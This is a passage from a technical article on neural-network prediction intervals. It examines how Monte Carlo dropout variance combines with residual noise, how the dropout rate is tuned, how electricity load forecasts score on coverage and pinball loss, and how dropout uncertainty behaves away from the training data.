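where x′ stands for the held-out inputs and the variance is over possible training sets. They pointed out that R therefore overestimates the noise in any finite sample, which makes the intervals conservative, and that the excess disappears as the training data grow. Their procedure adds V to R all the same. Even with plenty of data, this is harmless only if V also becomes small, and dropout variance need not shrink as data accumulate.

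The effect on coverage is easy to calculate if the errors are normal with mean zero and mean square R, and if V is the same for every forecast. The interval reaches z√(V + R) to either side, which is z√(1 + V/R) standard deviations of the actual error. Its coverage is

2Φ(z√(1 + V/R)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The 3-4-5 example treated the 4 as pure noise. If it was already the total error, as it is when it comes from held-out forecasts, the 95% interval is 25% too wide and holds 98.6% of outcomes. Other ratios give:

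| V/R | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 93.4% | 97.2% |
| 0.56 (the 3-4-5 example) | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Double counting alone can't explain every row. If V equals the network's true variance, it can't exceed R, which includes that variance, so the 90% interval's coverage is at most 98.0%. Higher coverage suggests that V also overstates the network's variance.

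In the simulation, V overstated the model's error at a dropout rate of 20%. R was 7.0 and the true noise variance was 1, so the model's own squared error was about 6. If V had been 6, the 90% interval would have covered 97.5% of outcomes and missed seven or eight of the 300 test points. It missed at most one. For coverage to exceed 99.5%, V must have been above 13, more than twice the error it was supposed to measure. At rates of 5% and 10%, an accurate V would have given coverage of about 97%. The observed 98% is within sampling error of that, so double counting alone may explain the excess coverage at those rates.

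### Residuals from training and held-out data

The size of R depends on which residuals the forecaster uses. In the bakery example, suppose the forecast is the average of four past Mondays. The noise variance is 16 and the correct value of V is 4, so the error in forecasting the next Monday has a variance of 20.

The four past Mondays lie closer to their own average than to the true one, because they helped to determine it. Their mean squared residual is 16 × (1 − 1/4) = 12 in expectation. For new Mondays it is the full 20. If each estimate takes its expected value, a 95% interval has the following coverage:

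| Residual term | Value | Coverage without V | Coverage with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 12 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Held-out residuals | 20 | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Held-out residuals minus V | 16 | 92.0% | 95.0% |

Training residuals underestimate even the noise, and adding the correct V doesn't make up the shortfall. Held-out residuals give the right total without V. A large network trained on few points can fit them much more closely than an average can, so the gap between the first two rows may be far wider in practice.

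Heskes measured coverage on an artificial problem with 50 training points. Intervals that used training residuals and ignored the model's variance contained 58% of test points, against a target of 68%. Using held-out residuals and accounting for the model's variance raised this to 65%, with most of the improvement coming from the residuals. No training data had to be set aside, because each bootstrap resample already leaves out about 37% of the points. Each point's residual was computed from the average forecast of the networks in the ensemble that were trained without it.

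Held-out residuals can still be somewhat too small if the forecaster used the same data to choose settings such as the dropout rate, because the chosen settings are partly those that happened to suit that sample. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues warn about this in a footnote and recommend separate data for tuning and for estimating the noise.

### Subtracting the model's variance

Since R alone gives about the right total, a forecaster might simply drop V. But then the interval could not widen on an unusual day such as New Year's Eve. A better solution is to keep V and remove its average from R:

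η² = V(x) + (R − V̄),

where V̄ is the average dropout variance on the held-out data. With R = 16 and V̄ = 9, the noise estimate is 7. On a typical day, V is 9 and η is 4, which matches the observed errors. On a day when V is 29, η rises to 6. Without the subtraction, the two values would be 5 and 6.7.

Heskes proposed a subtraction of this kind in 1997, twenty years before Zhu and Laptev's paper. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which follows the same approach, writes it for each held-out point as

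r² = max((y − f̂(x))² − V(x), 0).

A second network then learns to predict r² from the inputs. If the noise level is constant, averaging the r² values is enough. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) does this for a bootstrap ensemble.

The formula sets negative values to zero because a variance can't be negative. Doing this at each point biases the estimate upwards, because many individual squared errors are smaller than V even when their average is larger. If the errors are normal with variance 16 and V is 9 throughout, the average of r² is 10.4 instead of 7. The 95% interval then holds 96.9% of outcomes, so the correction removes only about half of the excess coverage. Subtracting the average V from the average squared error, then setting the result to zero if it is negative, avoids this bias when the noise is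 constant.

This bias may help explain why the 90% intervals in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* contained between 94% and 96% of outcomes in the test period. The paper applied the method to hourly bike rentals in Washington, using 50 bootstrap networks. The paper itself suggests that its noise network needed more tuning, and cites earlier work that found the same over-coverage tendency in bootstrap intervals. *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (2022) also describes intervals that combine bootstrap variance with out-of-sample residuals as generally conservative.

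Subtraction also can't correct a V that is far too large. At the 20% dropout rate in the simulation, V exceeded R, so the noise estimate would have been zero. Even with V alone, the 90% interval would still have held more than 97% of outcomes. A forecaster who finds that V̄ is larger than R can conclude that the dropout variance is not a measure of the model's error.

### Residuals from the test data

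The simulation by Calvo-Pardo and colleagues is a weaker test of the intervals than it appears, because they computed R, the average squared error, from the same 300 test points they used to measure coverage. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval based on R alone will cover about 95% of those points, however bad the forecasts are.

At the lowest dropout rate, 0.5%, all five hidden units stay on in 97.5% of passes. If each forecast draws its own random dropout patterns, all 30 passes are identical in 47% of forecasts, so V is exactly zero and the interval's width comes only from R. The near-nominal coverage at this rate is therefore mostly due to R.

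A separate validation set would probably have given similar results in this simulation, because all the points came from one process. An R estimated from 300 independent normal errors is typically off by about 8%, which moves the coverage of a 95% interval by about one percentage point. But the simulation does not test what happens when R comes from an earlier period that was easier or harder to forecast than the current one. This can happen with real series, and appears to have happened with Uber's four validation months.

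The nonlinear process shows that prediction intervals can have good coverage even when the model fits poorly. The dropout network had a mean squared error of about 20, although the true noise variance was 0.49, so nearly 98% of R came from misfit. The 95% intervals still covered 96% of the test points because R was large enough to match the errors. They extended at least 8.8 units on either side of the forecast, whereas 1.4 units would have been enough with the true function.

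The two ensembles had mean squared errors between 3.4 and 5.4 on the same process, and their 95% intervals contained 95% or 96% of outcomes. The dropout network's coverage was almost identical, although its squared error was 3.7 to 5.9 times as large. A forecaster who mistook an R of 20 for noise would conclude that no better model could narrow the interval, but either ensemble would have roughly halved its width.

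The ensembles' good coverage has the same cause. For both, Calvo-Pardo and colleagues divide the variance between networks by the number of networks before adding it to R. Dividing gives the correct variance for an average of independent forecasts. They don't divide it for dropout, where all the passes come from one trained network. With 30 networks and a variance between them as large as R, the ensemble's interval would be only 1.7% wider than one based on R alone, and coverage would rise from 95% to 95.4%. The comparison is therefore largely between dropout intervals based on R plus V and ensemble intervals based on little more than R, with R calculated from the test data.

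Dividing by the number of networks also assumes that they make independent errors. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues checked this by resampling the test inputs and found an average correlation of 0.01 between the networks' mean predictions, but the forecast errors suggest that the networks' errors were not independent. If the networks were unbiased and their errors independent, going from 30 networks to 70 would cut the squared error due to the ensemble itself by more than half. In the linear process, at a dropout rate of 0.5%, the mean squared error fell only from 1.72 to 1.71. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves a model error of about 0.7 in both cases. The networks must have shared most of that error, which is plausible since they all learned from the same 1,200 points. The ensemble's variance term leaves out this shared error, but R compensates for it.

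### Choosing the dropout rate

V depends heavily on the dropout rate, and Calvo-Pardo and colleagues advise choosing the rate with the lowest out-of-sample error. In their linear process, that rate was 1% for all three numbers of passes, and the intervals it produced had close to nominal coverage.

The rule worked there because a network with five hidden units needs all of them, so the most accurate dropout rates were close to zero, where V is small and double counting has little effect. In a large network that tends to overfit, a much higher rate may give the best forecasts, and the rule doesn't ensure that V will then match the model's error. Accuracy may also barely depend on the rate. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of a material from the positions of its atoms.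 For material under compression, raising the dropout rate left the energy errors largely unchanged, and the paper concludes that there is no universal guideline for choosing the rate.

Perreault Levasseur, Hezaveh and Wechsler (2017), in *Uncertainties in Parameters Estimated with Neural Networks*, instead chose the dropout rate for its coverage. Their networks used simulated images to estimate eight properties of gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. They trained networks with dropout rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% and ran each of 1,000 new images through them 2,000 times. Intervals were too wide at 10% and 20%, slightly too narrow at 1% and about right at 3%, the rate they chose. Coverage at that rate was right only on average over the eight properties. For individual properties, the 68.3% intervals contained between 62.0% and 74.8%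 of the true values.

Other astronomers who adopted the approach arrived at very different dropout rates. *Analyzing interferometric observations of strong gravitational lenses* (2018) settled on 1%, *Strong lens modelling* (2021) on 5%, and *Morphological Parameters and Associated Uncertainties for 8 Million Galaxies* (2022) on 0.04% for one group of galaxies. A rate that gives good coverage for one network and data set therefore can't be assumed to work for another. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) notes that the results can also be sensitive to the penalty on large weights.

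Tuning the dropout rate for coverage works better for the networks of Perreault Levasseur and colleagues than for the sum V + R. Their networks learn the noise term from the training images. As they point out, this term also includes some of the network's error, but at a dropout rate of 1% the total was still slightly too small, so a larger V could correct it. When R comes from held-out errors, coverage is usually about nominal without dropout, and any increase in V raises it. A forecaster who tuned the rate for coverage would end up near zero and lose the extra width on difficult days. The exception is when R is too small for some other reason, as it probably was at Uber, and V then compensates for an unrelated error.

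Sluijterman and colleagues showed how such compensation can go unnoticed. In their version of Monte Carlo dropout, the noise variance is a setting, as in Gal and Ghahramani's original method. They searched for the noise variance and dropout rate that gave the best coverage at the 68% level, and remarked that tuning the two can produce almost any coverage on the training data. They then simulated 100 data sets from a cubic curve with constant noise. The 80% and 90% prediction intervals had close to the right coverage every time. Because they knew the true curve, they could also check the 80% confidence intervals, which depend on V alone. These contained the true value in every simulation for some inputs, but in hardly any for others.

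In a second simulation, based on house prices in Boston, the 80% prediction intervals from dropout had an average width of 0.98 and the confidence intervals 0.88. Squaring the ratio of the widths suggests that V made up about four-fifths of the total variance. The confidence intervals contained the true function too often, so V was too large, and tuning had reduced the noise term to compensate. Noise was therefore counted as model error, the reverse of what happened in the nonlinear process of Calvo-Pardo and colleagues, but the coverage of the prediction intervals looked acceptable in both cases. Sluijterman and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only needs intervals for one data set. It does matter to someone deciding whether to collect more data, because that would reduce the model's error but not the noise.

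If a forecaster tunes the dropout rate for coverage, coverage on the tuning data is no longer evidence that the intervals work. *Analyzing interferometric observations of strong gravitational lenses* acknowledges that its 68% intervals have 68% coverage on the validation set "by construction". *Complete Multi-Band Structural Characterization for 10 Million Galaxies* (2026) therefore tunes the rate on validation data and reports coverage on a separate test set. Each candidate rate requires training the network again, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Multiplying R by a fitted factor adjusts the width with less computation, but it also requires separate data for fitting and testing.

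## Electricity load forecasts and the test of the normal quantile

A forecaster can also correct for double counting by shrinking the residual noise term with a factor fitted to past coverage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) did this for electricity demand in *Short-term Load Forecasting with Deep Residual Networks*. They also reported coverage at four levels instead of one, so readers can check whether the errors follow the normal distribution used to set z.

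### Forecasting the next day's load

Chen and colleagues forecast the load, the total demand on an electricity system, for each hour of the following day. They tested their intervals on a North American utility's data for the year ending in October 1992 and used the previous year for validation.

Their model was a deep residual network, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. This makes a network with dozens of layers easier to train. "Residual" here refers to these corrections, not to forecast residuals. The point forecast was the average output of an ensemble of these networks.

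For the intervals, Chen and colleagues used a dropout rate of 10% and 100 passes. They took V from a single network and R from the errors of the whole ensemble. They estimated R separately for each hour of the day so that night and evening intervals could differ in width. Each R is therefore estimated from only 365 validation errors. If the errors are independent and normal, the estimate is typically off by about 7%, which changes the interval's width by less than 4%.

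The network's inputs included the actual temperature in the hour it was forecasting, which a utility would not know a day ahead. In a separate test of the point forecasts, adding random errors of about 1°F to the temperatures raised the average error only from 1.67% to 1.69%. Real weather forecasts can have larger errors, and those errors can run in the same direction all day. A utility would therefore need to compute R from forecasts that used predicted temperatures, or its intervals would be too narrow.

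### The factor β

Chen and colleagues changed the formula for the total variance to

η² = V + βR.

They chose the β that gave the best 90% and 95% intervals on the validation year. It was 0.79 for the utility and 0.77 for a second data set, from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014), which meant removing about a fifth of the residual variance in both cases.

Held-out residuals already contain the model's error, so adding V to R counts that error twice, and β should be below 1 to compensate. If V measures the error correctly and averages 21% of R, a β of 0.79 makes the average of η² equal to R. This is the same correction as subtracting the average V from R, except that the forecaster finds its size by trial. Without the correction, the intervals would be 10% too wide, and under normality the 95% intervals would contain 96.9% of outcomes.

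The same β could arise if V were too large, since a smaller noise term would offset the excess. Chen and colleagues got similar results with dropout rates between 5% and 20%, although in the toy network from the first section, V is almost five times as large at 20% as at 5%. Their networks may have adapted to the rate during training, or a refitted β may have offset the difference. It is unclear which happened, because they published neither V nor the values of β at other rates.

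Another possible cause is heavy tails. Because R averages squared errors, a few very large errors raise it by more than they widen the range that holds 90% of errors. The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. If the errors had a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the right β would be 0.68 at the 90% level and 0.88 at the 95% level, even with V equal to zero. A compromise between these would be close to 0.79. But intervals built with that β would hold about 78% of outcomes at z = 1, and Chen and colleagues found 71%, so tails that heavy are unlikely to be the main explanation.

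Chen and colleagues also fitted β with a single network and then applied it to the R of the more accurate ensemble. This probably mattered little, because the intervals would be only about 1% too wide if averaging the networks reduced the squared error by 10%.

### Coverage at four levels

If the errors are normal but η is off by some percentage, the intervals are too wide or too narrow by that percentage at every level. The last column of this table tests that. It converts each empirical coverage into the number of standard deviations that would hold that share of a normal distribution, and divides by z:

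| z | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Implied width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 68.27% | 71.14% | 1.06 |
| 1.280 | 80% | 81.72% | 1.04 |
| 1.645 | 90% | 90.02% | 1.00 |
| 1.960 | 95% | 94.15% | 0.97 |

The ratio falls from 1.06 to 0.97, so no single rescaling of η can correct the coverage at all four levels. Narrowing every interval by 6% would correct it at z = 1 but reduce the coverage of the 95% interval to about 93%.

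More of the errors were near the centre and in the tails than in a normal distribution. About 71.1% were smaller than η, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution, and 5.9% were larger than 1.96η, compared with 5%. The remaining 23.0% were between η and 1.96η, compared with 26.7% for a normal distribution.

Chen and colleagues fitted β at the 90% and 95% levels, so good coverage at those levels was to be expected if the test year resembled the validation year. The other two levels are a more independent test, and coverage at both was further from nominal.

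The strength of this evidence depends on how long forecast errors persist. The test year had 8,784 hours. If the hours were independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points at z = 1 and 0.2 at z = 1.96, and chance could not explain either deviation. But a warm day can make all 24 of its hourly forecasts wrong. If each day counted as one independent case, the standard errors would be 2.4 and 1.1 points, and chance could explain both deviations. The true standard errors are probably between these two sets of values.

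Forecast errors on other energy data have a similar shape. For example, the 2026 paper *Forecasting Energy Consumption using Recurrent Neural Networks* found fat tails and a slight positive skew in the errors of an LSTM network.

### Mixing quiet and noisy hours

A mixture of quiet and noisy hours can produce this shape even if the errors in each hour are normal. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.70η in half of the hours and 1.23η in the other half. The average variance is then almost η², so η is right overall, but many small errors come from the quiet hours and most of the large ones come from the noisy hours. At the four values of z, the intervals would contain 71.5%, 81.7%, 90.0% and 94.2% of outcomes, very close to what Chen and colleagues found.

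Their separate R for each hour of the day should have removed most of the difference between night and evening, but R was the same at 4 p.m. on a mild April day as at 4 p.m. in an August heatwave. For this test, they also left out the inputs that marked seasons, weekends and holidays. The network could still recognise weekends from the loads on the same weekday in earlier weeks, but it probably made larger errors on holidays.

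If noise varies over time, large errors should come in clusters. *An Optimal Energy Production Problem with Energy Source Switching* (2026) subtracted a seasonal average from Italian electricity demand net of renewable generation and found such clusters in the remaining deviations, whose squares were strongly correlated over time. The deviations also had heavier tails than a normal distribution. However, a seasonal average is a much cruder model than a neural network and leaves more of this pattern in the errors.

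In the mixture above, the 95% intervals contain 99.5% of outcomes in quiet hours but only 88.9% in noisy ones. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.06 brings average coverage to 95%, but coverage in the noisy hours rises only to 90.6%. Correcting this imbalance requires a noise term that changes with conditions.

### Pinball loss and the Winkler score

The normal quantile may give useful forecasts even if errors are not normal. In *On normality assumption in residual simulation for probabilistic load forecasting*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2015) therefore tested whether simulating normal errors improved load forecasts, instead of testing the errors for normality. The results varied between data sets and models. Hong recalled proposing more complex distributions to the electricity cooperative that had commissioned the work, but the project owner there replied that its clients needed something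 as simple as the normal distribution.

Xie and colleagues judged the forecasts by pinball loss, which scores one quantile at a time. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

If a bakery forecasts a 95% quantile of 110 loaves, sales of 120 give a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and sales of 100 give a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The average loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes fall below the forecast. Averaging the loss over many quantiles gives a score for the whole distribution, and lower scores are better.

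The Winkler score of a prediction interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, where α is the intended share of outcomes outside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20. In the bakery example of the first section, the 90% interval ran from 91.8 to 108.2, a width of 16.4. Sales of 105 give a score of 16.4, and sales of 110 give 16.4 + 20 × 1.8 = 52.4. The Winkler score is also 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, so for a given α, the score and the sum rank intervals in the same order.

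Chen and colleagues used both scores on the GEFCom2014 data, with 2011 as the test year. The best competing method was quantile regression averaging, from *Probabilistic load forecasting via Quantile Regression Averaging on sister forecasts* by Liu, Nowotarski and colleagues. This method takes point forecasts from several similar models and fits a regression for each quantile, without assuming a normal distribution.

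| Method | Pinball | Winkler, 50% interval | Winkler, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, single model | 3.22 | 26.35 | 56.38 |
| Quantile regression averaging | 2.85 | 25.04 | 55.85 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.52 | 22.41 | 42.63 |

Chen and colleagues also listed a pinball loss of 7.44 for a method from *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016). That figure is an average over twelve month-long forecasts, so it is not comparable with scores for day-ahead forecasts.

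Compared with quantile regression averaging, the network reduced the pinball loss by 12% and the 90% Winkler score by 24%. Chen and colleagues concluded that their model captures uncertainty well, but more accurate point forecasts also lower both scores. If all errors and intervals shrank by half, the scores would halve and coverage would stay the same. Accuracy alone would have reduced the three scores by the same percentage, so the larger reduction in the 90% Winkler score suggests better outer quantiles. This doesn't show that dropout was responsible, because Chen and colleagues did not score intervals based on R alone.

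The Winkler scores provide a second check on whether the errors are normal. If they are, and every interval is correct, the 90% score is 1.62 times the 50% score, even if the noise varies from hour to hour. Chen and colleagues got a ratio of 1.90. With normal errors and constant noise, the intervals would have to be about a third too narrow or half again too wide to produce that ratio. Since β was fitted to coverage, heavy tails or unmodelled changes in noise are more likely explanations than widths that far off.

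### Student t intervals

If the tails are heavy in every hour, a forecaster can keep η and replace z with a multiplier from a t distribution. The coverage figures for the utility fit a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom and a standard deviation 3% larger than η about as well as they fit the mixture of quiet and noisy hours. The multipliers would then be:

| Nominal coverage | Normal | Student t |
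|---|---|---|
| 68.27% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 1.65 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.05 |

The difference is largest at 99%, a level that Chen and colleagues did not test.

Pourkamali-Anaraki instead trained networks to directly predict the centre, scale and degrees of freedom of a t distribution for each input. Training maximises the probability that the predicted distributions assign to the observed outcomes. The interval is the centre plus or minus the scale times the t quantile, so its width can vary with the input, as can the heaviness of the distribution's tails.

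On the artificial data with outliers, the t network and a network with normal outputs both had 95% coverage, but the t intervals were 18% narrower. On a data set of energy loads in buildings, the t network had a median coverage of 88% to 90% and median widths between 5.9 and 8.2. The normal network's intervals covered more than 90% but were between 15.6 and 49.5 wide, on a scale that spans only 37 units.

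Tail shape can explain only a small part of that gap. For the same standard deviation, the 90% interval of a t distribution with five degrees of freedom is just 5% narrower than a normal one. The normal network must have predicted standard deviations that were far too large, probably because outliers strongly affected its training. Networks trained on pinball loss, which assume no distribution, also had narrow intervals. On the student performance data set, their intervals contained 89% to 90% of outcomes and were about as narrow as the t network's.

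Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, found a similar benefit on German electricity demand. They trained Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, using normal and t likelihoods, and forecast demand for the next two days. In eight of nine network designs, the t likelihood scored significantly better on the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. Calibration was about the same with both likelihoods, so the gain seems to have come from better forecasts and narrower intervals.

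A forecast can have a better score but much worse coverage. Vaca-Rubio, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, forecast hourly traffic on satellite links with networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Their 90% intervals held 84% of outcomes with normal outputs and only 33% with t outputs, although the t version had the better continuous ranked probability score. Even with the t distribution's heavy tails, intervals can be too narrow if the scale is too small. They trained on only about two weeks of data for each satellite beam, which is very little for learning how often rare surges occur.

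### Skewed errors

The t distribution is symmetric, so it does not help when errors are larger on one side. Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves*, note that forecast errors for load, wind and solar power are often both skewed and heavy-tailed. Grid operators hold upward reserves in case demand net of wind and solar is higher than forecast, and downward reserves in case it is lower. They therefore need to know how often outcomes fall above the interval and how often they fall below it.

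Total coverage can be close to nominal even when the errors are skewed. In an extreme case, the errors follow an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero. No outcome can then be more than one standard deviation below the forecast, so none falls below the lower end of a 95% interval built with the normal quantile, while 5.2% lie above the upper end. Coverage is 94.8%, but an operator who sized upward reserves from the upper end would run short about twice as often as the intended 2.5%. An interval with 2.5% of misses on each side would run from 0.97 standard deviations below the forecast to 2.69 above it. Chen and colleagues counted misses on both sides together, so readers cannot detect skew from their coverage figures.

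When errors grow in proportion to the quantity being forecast, a simple remedy is to forecast its logarithm, as Uber did. A forecaster can also use past errors to set separate multipliers for the upper and lower bounds, or use a distribution with a parameter for skew. *Online Distributional Regression* (2024) used one such distribution, Johnson's S_U, for German electricity prices. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) let the variance, skew and tail heaviness depend on the inputs, because the shape of the price distribution changed from year to year.

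Hsia and colleagues found no benefit from a skewed version of the normal distribution, even on artificial data with skewed noise. But they estimated the skew from the network's random passes, using only ten at a time in training. Those passes reflect uncertainty about the weights, so their skew may not match the skew of the noise. The result is therefore weak evidence against modelling skew in the residuals.

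Allowing for asymmetry also doesn't guarantee coverage of extreme outcomes. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested forecasts of British day-ahead prices that estimated each quantile separately. The 90% intervals of a standard regression benchmark contained 89.3% of all prices, but only 6% of those above £200 per megawatt-hour. Even ideal intervals would miss more than 10% of prices selected for being unusually high, but the choice of model made a large difference. An LSTM network covered 12% of the prices above £200 and a quantile regression forest covered 71%, although their overall scores were similar. The forest builds its quantiles from prices in the training data, so it can reproduce past spikes but cannot forecast above the highest price in that data.

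## Forecasts far from the training data

Since the residual noise R is the same for every input, only the dropout variance V can widen the interval for an input unlike those in the training data. It should do so if it measures model uncertainty, which should be large where data are scarce and shrink as data accumulate. Researchers have disputed whether dropout variance measures model uncertainty since Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method.

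### The case for the Bayesian reading

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution over the network's weights, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is impractical. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the distribution from a simpler family that differs least from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

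Gal and Ghahramani approximated the posterior over the weights with the family of distributions that dropout generates, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. They showed that minimising the divergence between this approximation and the true posterior leads to the same objective as ordinary dropout training with weight decay. On this reading, training a network with dropout fits an approximate posterior. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, which is built from layers of Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions). The derivation holds for any network depth and activation function, as long as dropout is applied before every layer of weights.

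There is also a more direct reason to expect a small V near the data. For a training example with outcome y, the average squared error over many dropout passes is

(y − f̄)² + V.

Apart from weight decay, dropout training minimises the average of this sum over the training examples. It therefore penalises V only at the training inputs, so V could stay low there and rise elsewhere.

Gal and Ghahramani's experiment with carbon dioxide readings seemed to confirm this. They trained a five-layer network on about 200 readings and used it to forecast far beyond the last one. With dropout off, it produced an implausible value with no indication that the value was unreliable. With dropout on, the average was still implausible, but the outputs were widely spread. The network used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a network with tanh,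 which levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani attributed the difference to the activation functions, which correspond to different Gaussian processes. How much V grows far from the data is thus partly an assumption the forecaster makes by choosing the activation function.

They also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets, and dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten. But they split each data set at random, so the test points came from the same regions as the training points. The comparison therefore supports dropout for inputs like the training data but provides little evidence about inputs far from it.

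### Data with a gap

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout on inputs outside the training data in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left a gap from −0.5 to 0.5 in the training data. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

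The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 15%. Djupskås and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. They drew the Bayesian network's weights from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough.

At all three sample sizes, the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow bands near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the outermost points. The dropout band had almost the same width everywhere and was sometimes narrower away from the data. Raising the noise widened the dropout band, but the band was still about as wide in the gap as elsewhere.

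A second test used a two-dimensional surface with a circular hole in the training data. Even with 10,000 training points and larger layers, the dropout network's variance was the same inside the hole as outside, although its errors inside were large. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, fitted the surrounding data about as well, and its variance rose in the hole.

Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the dropout network from different random seeds. Each network had a flat band, but the networks' forecasts differed most where there were no data, so combining them restored much of the missing widening. The combined band looked even more like those of the two Bayesian methods when the researchers trained the networks without dropout.

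In a toy problem like this, the researcher knows the true function and where the data are missing, so a failure is easy to see. One failure is enough to show that V doesn't automatically rise away from the data, but not how often V fails to rise in networks with hundreds of inputs or at other dropout rates. The Gaussian process also isn't ground truth, because with the kernel that Djupskås and colleagues chose, its uncertainty grows away from the data by assumption, whatever the function does there. They call for further experiments before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout entirely.

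### Dropout with a single weight

The flat band seems to conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, in which the spread of a ReLU network grew. A model with one weight suggests why both can happen. Let the forecast be wx, where x is the input, and apply dropout to the input at rate q. Each pass then gives one of two outputs:

- zero, with probability q
- wx/(1 − q), with probability 1 − q. The division is the usual rescaling.

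The average output is wx, as intended. The average of the squared output is (1 − q) × w²x²/(1 − q)², or w²x²/(1 − q). Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

V = w²x²/(1 − q) − w²x² = w²x²q/(1 − q).

This formula does not include the number of observations. If w is 2, x is 3 and q is 10%, the forecast is 6 and V is 4, so the standard deviation is 2. For the same w, the standard deviation is 2 whether the model was trained on a hundred observations or a million.

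The variance of a forecast from ordinary least squares does shrink. With noise variance σ² and n training inputs whose mean square is s², it is

σ²x²/(ns²).

If σ and s are both 1, the standard deviation at x = 3 is 0.3 after a hundred observations and 0.003 after a million.

Training with dropout changes w but doesn't solve the problem. Without weight decay, minimising the squared error plus V makes w equal to (1 − q) times the least-squares slope, whatever the sample size. As data accumulate, the least-squares slope converges to its true value and V to a value above zero.

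V also grows with the size of an input, not with its rarity. It is zero at x = 0 even if no training input was near zero, and large at x = 100 even if the training data included thousands of such inputs. In the carbon dioxide experiment, later dates were larger inputs, so the formula predicts a widening band. In the data of Djupskås and colleagues, the gap was centred on zero, and the inputs outside the training range were only slightly larger than those inside it. Real networks have several layers and constant terms, so the formula is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

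In this model, the dropout variance and the least-squares variance are both proportional to x², so dropout gets only the scale wrong. If the forecasting function is nonlinear, dropout can also misstate how the variance changes with x.

### More data without less variance

V does not always fall as data accumulate, although users of the method often expect it to. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026), for example, uses Monte Carlo dropout for model uncertainty, which it describes as typically decreasing with more data and more training. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that dropout can fail to reduce V in a network of any architecture. If a forecaster copies every training example the same number of times and keeps the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights fixed, the distribution of dropout outputs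 does not change, because the training objective is an average over examples and copying them all leaves that average unchanged.

Osband and colleagues call the result "somewhat contrived", since nobody collects exact copies. But many new observations from the same process have a similar effect, because the average loss stabilizes. Dropout's random switching then still produces the same spread around a function that the data have already determined.

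Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a forecaster who follows Gal and Ghahramani's formula would reduce the weight decay λ as data accumulate, which would change the trained network. In the formula, λ is inversely proportional to the number of training examples if the prior and the noise level stay the same. Reducing λ is a possible defence, but in the one-weight model it moves V in the wrong direction, because a smaller penalty allows a larger w, which increases V.

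### Why V cannot rise between two clusters

Foong and colleagues proved a separate limit on the shape of V, which must be convex in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs. This means that V never rises above the straight line between two points on its curve. In the toy network of the first section, V was d/(1 − d) times the sum of the squared contributions a₁ to a_K. In a ReLU network, each contribution is zero on one side of a boundary and grows linearly on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, and a sum of such curves is convex.

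V therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at two inputs anywhere on the straight line between them. If V is 1 at one cluster of training data and 2 at another, it is at most 2 everywhere between them, however wide the gap. This holds for any optimiser, prior or dropout rate.

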